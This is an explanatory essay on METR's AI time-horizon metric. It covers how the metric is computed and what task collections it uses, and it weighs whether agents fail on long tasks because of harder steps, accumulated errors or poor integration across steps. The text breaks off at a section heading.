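# What AI time horizons measure: harder steps or longer chains of steps

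## How time horizons are measured and what the dispute is about

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Since March 2025 it has reported many of its results as time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours.

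Most tests of AI systems report a percentage of correct answers. Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, and new systems soon reach the top of any given test. Time horizons use hours of human work instead, so GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can appear on the same chart as the systems of 2026. That chart has become one of the best known in the field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US Senator Bernie Sanders.

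In a note on the measure's limits, METR describes a time horizon as the amount of human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for four hours, and METR adds that AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is only worth automating if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

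METR's measurements show that AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. People disagree about why. Longer tasks may contain harder steps, or they may only give agents more chances to fail. The hard part may also be keeping track, from one step to the next, of what has happened and what the work is for. Forecasts of when AI systems could take over long research projects depend on which of these explanations is right.

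### From timed people to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that could be scored automatically. One of the shorter tasks, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One of the longest, which takes about eight hours, is to write custom code for graphics processors so that a program for testing trading strategies runs thirty times faster.

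Kwa and colleagues then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and knew the field but had no prior knowledge of the particular task. They used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, they computed the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. This excluded many failed attempts, since people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on tasks above the very shortest. For 21 tasks without measured times, researchers supplied an estimate.

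Kwa and colleagues then tested AI agents on the tasks. Each agent consisted of an AI model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see their output. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at a level that represented human performance.

Each agent now had a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each, and the researchers drew a smooth curve through them. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, and its horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. In its simplest form it reads

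p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task with human time t. When t equals h the fraction t/h is 1, so the chance is exactly one half, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls on either side. Kwa and colleagues write the same thing as σ(b·(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)); substituting one into the other gives the line above.

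An agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.8 has about a 75% chance of success on a one-hour task, because t/h is 0.25, 0.25^0.8 is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75. On a 16-hour task, t/h is 4 and 4^0.8 is about 3.03, so the chance is 1/4.03, or about 25%. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the formula gives 0.8. This requires (t/h)^b = 0.25, so t = 4 × 0.25^(1/0.8), which is about 0.71 hours, or 42 minutes. An agent with a four-hour time horizon therefore fails about one in five tasks that take a person 42 minutes.

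By the same arithmetic, doubling the horizon raises success rates by less than the word "doubling" suggests. If h rises from four hours to eight and b stays the same, success on one-hour tasks rises from 75% to about 84%, and success on 16-hour tasks from 25% to about 36%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.8 to 1. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and METR explains that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens and can cross the 80% line sooner. The agent's 80% horizon then falls even though it hasn't got worse at any task. Collections of this size are too small to measure 99% horizons. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks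 in each band of task length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

A time horizon can be defined without a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, take p(t) to be a given AI's average success rate on tasks from some population that take humans time t, and assume that p(t) always falls as t grows. The horizon for probability q is then the one value of t at which p(t) = q. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve, using item response theory, a statistical method that infers task difficulty and model ability from the pattern of successes and failures. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, whereas outside that range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from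 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than the logistic baseline, so the pattern is probably not just an artifact of the fitting.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To see how much the doubling time depended on the particular tasks, they randomly resampled task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculated it. Each system's horizon was quite uncertain, but the errors were correlated, because a sample with too many hard tasks lowers every system's horizon. They therefore had more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon.

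### What the task collections contain

The original 170 tasks came from three sources. Sixty-six were "software atomic actions", single steps of 1 to 30 seconds that METR wrote so that it could place the weak models of 2019 to 2022 on the scale. Another 97 came mainly from HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR had already calibrated on people and that ranged from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research engineering problems, each given a fixed rating of eight hours. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and the researchers gave each task in a large family less weight so that no one theme could dominate.

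In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced this with a larger collection of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The number of tasks with a human time of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times. The rest have estimates, which is understandable because paying several skilled engineers to spend days on the same problem is expensive. But this means human times are least well measured at the end of the scale where the newest systems fall. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole collection rely on an expert's estimate.

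Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The overall trend looks more robust, since ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in human times change the horizons considerably but the doubling time by less than 10%.

A time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the staff who maintained that code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. So a four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a competent newcomer four hours. Someone who has worked on the project for a year might need well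 under an hour for the same task.

Unlike much real work, all of these tasks are well defined and self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

By February, METR (2026) was reporting that even TH1.1 was nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems solved too much of it for their scores to distinguish them. METR responded on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from new tests using a new task collection, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes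 reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement. Here too, the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

### Where the figures stand

The table gives 50% time horizons for several well-known systems. The values for GPT-2 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues, the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's note on limitations, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current estimates. The others come from Lee. METR changed its task collection in early 2026, so the rows don't all come from the same tasks.

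| AI system | Developer | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours |
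| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | at least 16 hours |

The lower rows need more caution than the upper ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about an elevenfold range. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He explains that the intervals have grown because METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't to find the limit of its ability, and the newer systems solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released just two months earlier, but the error bars are too wide to show whether progress had sped up or the estimate had jumped by chance. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR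 gives only a lower bound, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks.

Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve-fitting that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

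Kwa and colleagues originally found that horizons had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, though the most recent systems lay above that trend. With TH1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. It published those estimates before the March correction, which would have slowed the recent trend somewhat. Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. The reported doubling time for the November update, which uses the TH2 tasks, is about 3.6 months. That figure is second-hand and deserves less weight than the others, but it falls within their range. If it is right, growth has kept roughly its recent pace on much longer tasks.

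The results above are for software and research tasks. METR applied the same method in other areas and found horizons of similar length in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the systems process images poorly. According to the note on limitations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world.

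### Three explanations for the same fall

On METR's tasks, AI success rates are strongly related to how long the tasks take humans. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across systems. However, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a separate test it built from paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes. METR mentions this result in its note and says the cause is unknown.

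Where success does fall, human time alone doesn't explain why, because tasks that take the same time can be very different. A two-hour task may be one bug that takes an expert two hours to understand, or it may be two dozen five-minute chores. METR plots both at the same point on its horizontal axis.

There are three possible explanations for why agents fail at long tasks. *Component difficulty* is how hard a single step is when the agent is given that step alone, with everything it needs. On this explanation, agents fail because long tasks are more likely to contain a step they can't reliably do even in isolation. *Accumulation* is the fall in success that comes only from having more steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, just as a longer run of coin tosses is less likely to come up all heads. *Integration* is carrying state, decisions and intent correctly from step to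 step, so that steps that succeed alone also succeed in sequence. An agent that does this badly may fail the whole task even if it is good at every step.

Suppose an agent has to build a small reporting tool in ten steps: read in customer records, clean them, store them, compute totals and so on until it produces a monthly summary. It must get every step right, and it succeeds on the whole task 48% of the time.

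| Explanation | Success on each step alone | Expected if steps only multiply | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 93% on all ten | 48% | 48% |
| Component difficulty | 99% on nine, 53% on one | 48% | 48% |
| Integration | 98% on all ten | 82% | 48% |

In the accumulation case, no step is hard. The agent passes each one 93% of the time, so it completes all ten 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). In the component-difficulty case, the agent is nearly perfect on nine steps, which together succeed 91% of the time, but it passes the tenth only 53% of the time. That step might involve a subtle problem in how the records refer to one another. The agent's overall success rate is again 48% (0.91 × 0.53 ≈ 0.48). To improve the first agent, an engineer would have to make it more careful on every step, whereas the second agent's success rate would rise to about 90% if it learned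 the one hard step.

When the difficulty lies in integrating steps, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gives the wrong success rate for the whole task. An agent that passes each step 98% of the time should finish ten of them 82% of the time, but this one finishes only 48% of the time. The difference comes from failures between the steps. Perhaps the agent stores dates with the day first in step three and reads them with the month first in step eight. Either format is fine by itself, and the agent would pass step eight if tested on it alone with a correctly described file. Or perhaps, by step nine, the agent has lost track of what the customer asked for in step one. Practice on isolated steps would help this agent little, because it could do each step perfectly and the mismatch between them would remain.

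METR's method scores only the finished task, so all three agents would enter the curve as the same 48%.

People often say "integration" when they mean accumulation. For example, an agent that succeeds 93% of the time on each step will complete ten steps only 48% of the time if the steps are independent, and people sometimes cite this as proof that agents cannot hold a long project together. The same calculation would apply to ten unrelated chores at ten different companies, so it is not evidence of a problem with integration. Finding such evidence requires measuring the agent's success rate on each step alone, multiplying the rates, and checking whether the agent does worse than that on the full sequence. An agent that checks its work may do better than the multiplied figure, because it can catch in step six a mistake it made in step two.

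The word "difficulty" also often causes confusion. Statisticians such as Nguyen and Fithian estimate the difficulty of a whole task from how often AI systems fail it. A task can score high on that scale because it has one hard step, very many easy ones, or steps that are awkward to fit together. Showing that long tasks are "more difficult" in this sense therefore does not show that they contain harder steps.

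The distinction between component difficulty and accumulation also depends on how someone divides a task into steps. The step that the agent passes only 53% of the time may consist of ten smaller steps with a success rate of about 94% each, since 0.94^10 is about 0.54. In that case, the hard step is a short chain of fairly easy ones. Or it may require a single idea that the agent lacks, in which case dividing it further would still leave a hard step. Two people can agree on every success rate and still describe the same agent differently, unless they first agree on what counts as a step.

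## The case that long tasks fail because there is more to carry through

When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it wrote that the main trouble for agents often seemed to be "stringing together longer sequences of actions", rather than a lack of skill or knowledge for single steps. METR was trying to explain why the best models of early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style questions but couldn't run a substantial project alone or reliably handle fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. The models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about 4 hours.

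David Rein of METR made this case more fully in a September 2025 podcast interview, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). He said that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted a measure that would capture this gap, so it tried to leave expertise out. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, although the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR intended this. He said the intuition behind the metric is something like "the number of actions that are required to complete this task", although he called that number very difficult to pin down. If timing works as he hopes for METR's tasks, the long ones are long mostly because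 they contain more actions.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, puts the idea more bluntly. It argues that tasks take people longer because "there are lots of steps", and that the randomness in a language model's output sooner or later produces a critical error. The post compares solving a problem to searching a tree of possible moves, as in chess. A strong player can handle a wide tree by ignoring nearly all the bad moves, but a deep tree requires many good moves in a row, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Building a video game with many levels is a deeper problem than building one with a couple. So an agent with any chance of an unrecoverable error at each step can never have an infinite time horizon. But the post also concedes that METR's eight-hour tasks are "a lot harder" than its three-second ones as well as longer,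 and that time horizons therefore measure both difficulty and length.

### A constant chance of failing

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, turned the idea into a model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He asks what it can mean for an agent to manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when the longer task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row.

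Suppose a task has n steps, the agent passes each one with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single failure sinks the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. The 50% point is the n for which p^n = 1/2, and taking logarithms gives n = ln(1/2) / ln(p). Write ε for the error per step, which is 1 − p. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln(1/2) is about −0.69, so

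n ≈ 0.69 / ε

An agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. For an agent that gets 99.5% right, that length is about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles it. A tester would need thousands of single-step trials to tell the two agents apart reliably.

METR's data record human minutes rather than steps, so Ord worked with minutes. He borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far. In Ord's model the hazard rate never changes, and the success rate at human time t is

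p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with a radioactive isotope, whose atoms have the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long they have already lasted. A one-hour horizon corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.2% for each minute of human work. The table compares the model's predictions for such an agent with those of METR's logistic curve, with the slope b set to 1.

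| Human time of the task | Constant hazard rate | METR's logistic curve (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, which answers Ord's question about the 16-hour task. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, so it can have a one-day horizon without having a two-day one.

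Under this model, an agent's 90% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people less than a minute. Ord estimated that if horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about four years after reaching 50%. That gap is about six doublings, so it would be closer to two years at the faster recent pace of doubling every four months.

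### How well the model fitted

Ord plotted his curves over METR's data for six agents. They fitted better than METR's own curves for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. He argued that his model should get the benefit of the doubt because it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He did not run a formal statistical test, and said that someone should.

A constant hazard rate also predicts the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. However, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with a prediction of about three times. The measured 80% horizons are all shorter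 than predicted, which makes noise a less convincing explanation, although all the systems faced the same tasks and so could share an error.

Ord claimed only that something like a constant hazard rate seemed roughly true, and only for METR's tasks. AI systems fail at some things that people do in seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, but quickly finish some calculations that take people a very long time. He also noticed that the people in METR's study did better on long tasks than his model predicted. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which under a constant hazard rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at going back and repairing earlier mistakes. The result could also come from averaging, because the group included people of different ability, and a mixture of constant hazard rates produces a curve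 that falls more slowly than a single constant rate would. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves. In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate after a new analysis found that hazard rates decline, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Even a perfect fit would not have shown that agents fail by accumulation. If tasks draw their steps at random from the same pool, an agent that fails at random on 1% of steps will have the same curve as one that always fails on a particular 1% of the steps in the pool and never on the rest. Both will complete about half of all 69-step tasks, but the second agent fails because some steps are too hard for it, not because errors accumulate. Running the same task many times would distinguish them, since the first agent would pass on some attempts and fail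 on others, while the second would pass every time or never.

### Why steady accuracy gains look exponential

The same arithmetic can explain why METR's chart kept climbing while scores on many short tests levelled off near the maximum. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) extend the formula to any success rate s, giving a horizon of ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of success on each step. They assume that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects itself, and they offer the result only as an illustration.

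As an agent's 50% horizon doubles repeatedly from one step to 128, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 98.9% and finally 99.5%. The first doubling takes an improvement of 21 percentage points, while the last, from 64 steps to 128, takes about half a point. On a test of single steps, this agent would seem to have nearly stopped improving.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason for the error per step to keep falling. The paper treats the time horizon as a function of that error. Error typically falls as a power law in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor divides the error by another fixed factor. Developers have multiplied their compute at a roughly steady rate, so the error should halve at regular intervals and the horizon should double at the same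 intervals.

Which number matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants the work done between checks to be right. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so each new model helps her less than the last. The other wants to hand over the longest task he can at a failure rate he can tolerate, so he gains from every further reduction in the error.

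This account explains why time horizons grow exponentially better than it explains how fast they grow. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If an agent's error per step followed that law, doubling the horizon every four to seven months would require roughly 90 times as much compute each time. Developers' compute has grown far more slowly, and counting better algorithms as extra compute probably doesn't close the gap. So the errors that limit agents must be shrinking faster than the law implies, perhaps because developers now train models directly on the kind of work agents do.

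The link between error and horizon doesn't depend on a constant hazard rate. Forethought's version of Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) includes a more general argument. If an agent's hazard rate falls by some factor at every point in a task, its horizons at all success rates lengthen by that factor, however the hazard rate varies during the task. The reverse is also true. METR's original estimates had the 50% and 80% horizons doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, which suggests that hazard rates were falling by about the same factor at every length. But agents could have achieved this by making mistakes less often or by learning to do more kinds of step.

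### When earlier steps make later ones harder

In Ord's model, every step is equally risky. A stronger version of the view, the integration explanation, holds instead that an agent's earlier steps can make its next step harder, even if the agent would easily pass that step in isolation. This could happen in several ways.

The simplest one requires no change in the agent. Each new step has to agree with all the decisions made before it, and those decisions accumulate. Suppose an agent does each step perfectly, but any two steps have a 0.03% chance of clashing, as when the agent in the reporting-tool example stored dates in one format and read them in another. A 69-step task contains 2,346 pairs of steps, so the agent finishes without a clash about half the time. A 138-step task contains 9,453 pairs, and the agent's chance falls to about 6%. Halving the chance of a clash per pair would lengthen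 this agent's horizon by only about 40%, whereas halving the error per step doubles the horizon of an agent with a constant hazard rate. In real projects, the risk of a clash grows more slowly with length, because engineers divide the work into parts that have little to do with one another.

Another mechanism is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues trace it to training. A language model learns to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors may well continue with another error. They found that accuracy per step fell as simple tasks went on, and that models which reason at length before answering suffered much less. Self-conditioning can shorten a time horizon only if agents can recover from their first mistake, because if one error always made the task fail, later errors would make no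 difference. The effect therefore matters most in ordinary work, where an agent can recover from a mistake but has to continue with it in its record.

An agent may also drift outside the conditions of its training. Short tasks are easier to write and take less compute to run than long ones, so models probably practise on far more of them. Late in a long run, an agent is working from a record of its own actions longer than almost anything it has trained on, and it may be less competent there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), although the individual decisions are simple. If drift is the problem, agents should get worse with length even when they have made no mistakes so far, which self-conditioning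 doesn't predict.

The last mechanism is poor management of time and compute. An agent can write a short function in one go, but on an eight-hour machine-learning problem it has to decide how long to train a model, which experiments to run in the remaining hours, and when to drop an approach that isn't working. An agent that misjudges how long commands take, or keeps repairing a failing approach, can run out of time without any single command being wrong. This can't account for much of the fall in success on METR's original tasks, since Ord lists lax resource constraints as one way they differ from real work. It fits RE-Bench better, because agents there work under fixed time limits of up to eight hours, but only seven of the original 170 tasks came from RE-Bench.

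On the accumulation version of the view, the hazard rate should stay flat, so an agent 100 steps into a task is as likely to fail on the next step as it was at the start. On the integration version, it should rise, because the agent has more to keep consistent, a longer record to work from and perhaps more of its own mistakes in view. The table shows two agents with the same 50% horizon. The second agent's hazard rate grows in proportion to the length already covered, as it nearly does in the example of clashing pairs.

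| Length of the task | Flat hazard rate | Rising hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 71% | 84% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 6% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | almost 0% |

An agent with an integration problem should therefore do better than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and much worse on long ones. If it regularly checks and repairs its work, it could offset the rise in its hazard rate or even reverse it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, also interprets a rising hazard rate as a sign of compounding errors, but only on the assumption that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues. METR's data can't be used to test that assumption, because each task has only one length.

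### Human minutes and agent steps

One objection is that METR measures tasks in human minutes, while the argument is about an agent's steps. Fixing one hard bug can take a person two hours, and so can doing two dozen small chores. If minutes don't track steps, a falling success rate on tasks that take people longer doesn't show that those tasks give the agent more chances to fail.

Part of this isn't a problem for the model. If tasks contain, on average, a fixed number of steps per human minute, that number cancels out, since doubling the minutes doubles the steps and squares the success rate whether a minute contains two steps or twenty. Ord similarly points out that in his model it doesn't matter how someone divides up an hour's work. An agent is as likely to get through a single hour-long task as through a series of much shorter ones that add up to an hour, because only the total counts.

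The number of steps per minute may change with task length, however. If longer tasks involve more thinking between actions, a task four times as long might contain only twice as many steps. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a constant risk per step would then complete 25% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%. Its hazard rate per human minute would appear to decline, although its risk per step stayed the same. The accumulation view is therefore compatible with some curves that seem to count against it, but this also makes it harder to test, because almost any gentle decline would fit unless someone counts the steps.

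*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that no single step count defines a long task. In its main example, the agent takes 98 actions over 22 minutes but makes only two changes that matter outside the run: it renames an account and sends a message to the wrong person. Failures can also inflate an agent's step count, since repeated errors can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A plot of success against steps taken would therefore show longer runs failing more often, partly because failing runs become long. The relevant number is how many steps a task requires, which METR's data don't include.

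Some of METR's tasks don't fit this picture even roughly. Rein described one in which the agent must find two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. The agent has to know which published attacks apply and how to adapt them, and Rein told Filan the task was perhaps more "expertise-heavy" than dependent on a long series of actions.

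Differences between kinds of work pose a similar problem. METR found much shorter horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for programming. In a constant-hazard model, this means that AI fails at 40 to 100 times the rate per minute on the first kind of work. Accumulation alone would explain this only if people took vastly more steps per minute when using a mouse. METR partly blames poor image processing, which is a weakness on single steps.

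## The case that long tasks contain harder work

METR calls the time horizon "a measure of the difficulty of a task" on its page of current estimates. People who favour the component-difficulty explanation take this literally. They think an eight-hour task takes an engineer eight hours because part of it is hard, and that agents fail at that part however few steps surround it.

### A rule against tasks that are only long

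METR accepts only "coherent, self-contained units of work" that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few hidden sentences doesn't count as a long task either, because many people or copies of an AI could each search a part.

The rule has a large effect on which long tasks are included. Some work takes a person eight hours because there is a lot of it, such as checking 300 invoices against 300 orders. The rule excludes this work because ten people could share it. Other work, such as finding a subtle bug, can take eight hours because the person gets stuck and has to work out what is going on. The rule allows this work because it can't be shared out in the same way. Longer jobs in ordinary office work often just contain more of the same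 work, but in METR's longer tasks, people probably spend more of the extra time thinking.

METR's choice of candidate tasks also tends to make the long tasks harder. In its note on limitations, METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that the selection could still be biased.

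The rule is weaker evidence for hard steps than it first appears. METR's own example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Each fix might be easy in isolation, in which case the difficulty would be one of integration. The rule also allows tasks that are hard because chances to fail accumulate. In a chain of 60 easy steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, nobody can divide the work, and the agent still has 60 chances to fail. The rule does remove bulk work that is long only because there is a lot of it.

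### What fills the long end

During 2025 the best systems' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours, so tasks of that length largely determined the year's headline figures. In the December 2025 post *How to game the METR plot*, LessWrong user shash42 counted 14 of these tasks. Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, whose published descriptions show that work of about this length is mostly machine-learning engineering or capture-the-flag challenges. The latter are security exercises in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

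Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a task's subject can matter. It passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, and never on tasks of two to four hours. Under the constant-hazard model, doubling the length should have lowered its success rate only to about 36%. The longer band held just six tasks, mostly capture-the-flag challenges, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on security work because of the danger of misuse. That is a guess, but if it is right, the model failed mainly because it hadn't learned this kind of work, not because the tasks were longer. The zeros also pulled down METR's fitted curve, which gave the model a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it passed more than half the time on tasks of one to two hours.

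shash42's practical worry was that the topics are public. A company could raise its horizon by training on security contests and machine-learning problems, and with 14 tasks in the range, one or two more successes would move the figure noticeably. An agent that improved this way would have learned new kinds of step, and might be no better at keeping a long project on track.

The long tasks added in the January 2026 collection, TH1.1, were much like the existing ones. They were HCAST tasks that METR had left out in 2025 and that later passed its quality checks. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the existing relationship between human time and difficulty might not hold for longer tasks, and could become unusually flat or steep. If the long tasks in a collection differ in kind from the short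 ones, a fall in success as tasks get longer combines the effects of length and subject.

### Specialist knowledge and taste

One possible reason long tasks are hard is that they require specialist knowledge. A one-minute task rarely requires more than writing a short function or looking up a fact, which any programmer can do. A task that takes a strong engineer all day and can't be divided up is more likely to require knowledge that a web search won't quickly supply. The modified-MD5 task that David Rein described is an example.

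Security and machine learning are among the subjects language models know best, but knowing about a method is different from knowing how to use it. An agent might describe an attack correctly in an exam and still not see how to adapt it to an altered cipher. Researchers could test whether this kind of knowledge is the obstacle by giving the agent the missing technique as a hint. If it is, the success rate should rise sharply. If the agent is instead making scattered slips across many steps, the hint should barely help.

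The other candidate is taste, the ability to make good choices that no test checks at the time. A ten-line function either works or it doesn't, but over a day's work an engineer also has to decide how to divide up the program and which experiment to run next. A month-long project adds questions about what the client wants and whether anyone will be able to maintain the code. An agent with poor taste would do worse as tasks lengthen, because longer tasks contain more of these choices and more work that depends on them.

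METR's older tasks leave little room for taste. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper as saying that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Taste therefore probably explains less of the fall in success on those tasks than it would in ordinary work. The November results are stronger evidence about taste. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scoring one argument needn't take long, so it is hard to attribute that weakness to length. The report's explanation is that companies improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer.

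### Tasks of the same length

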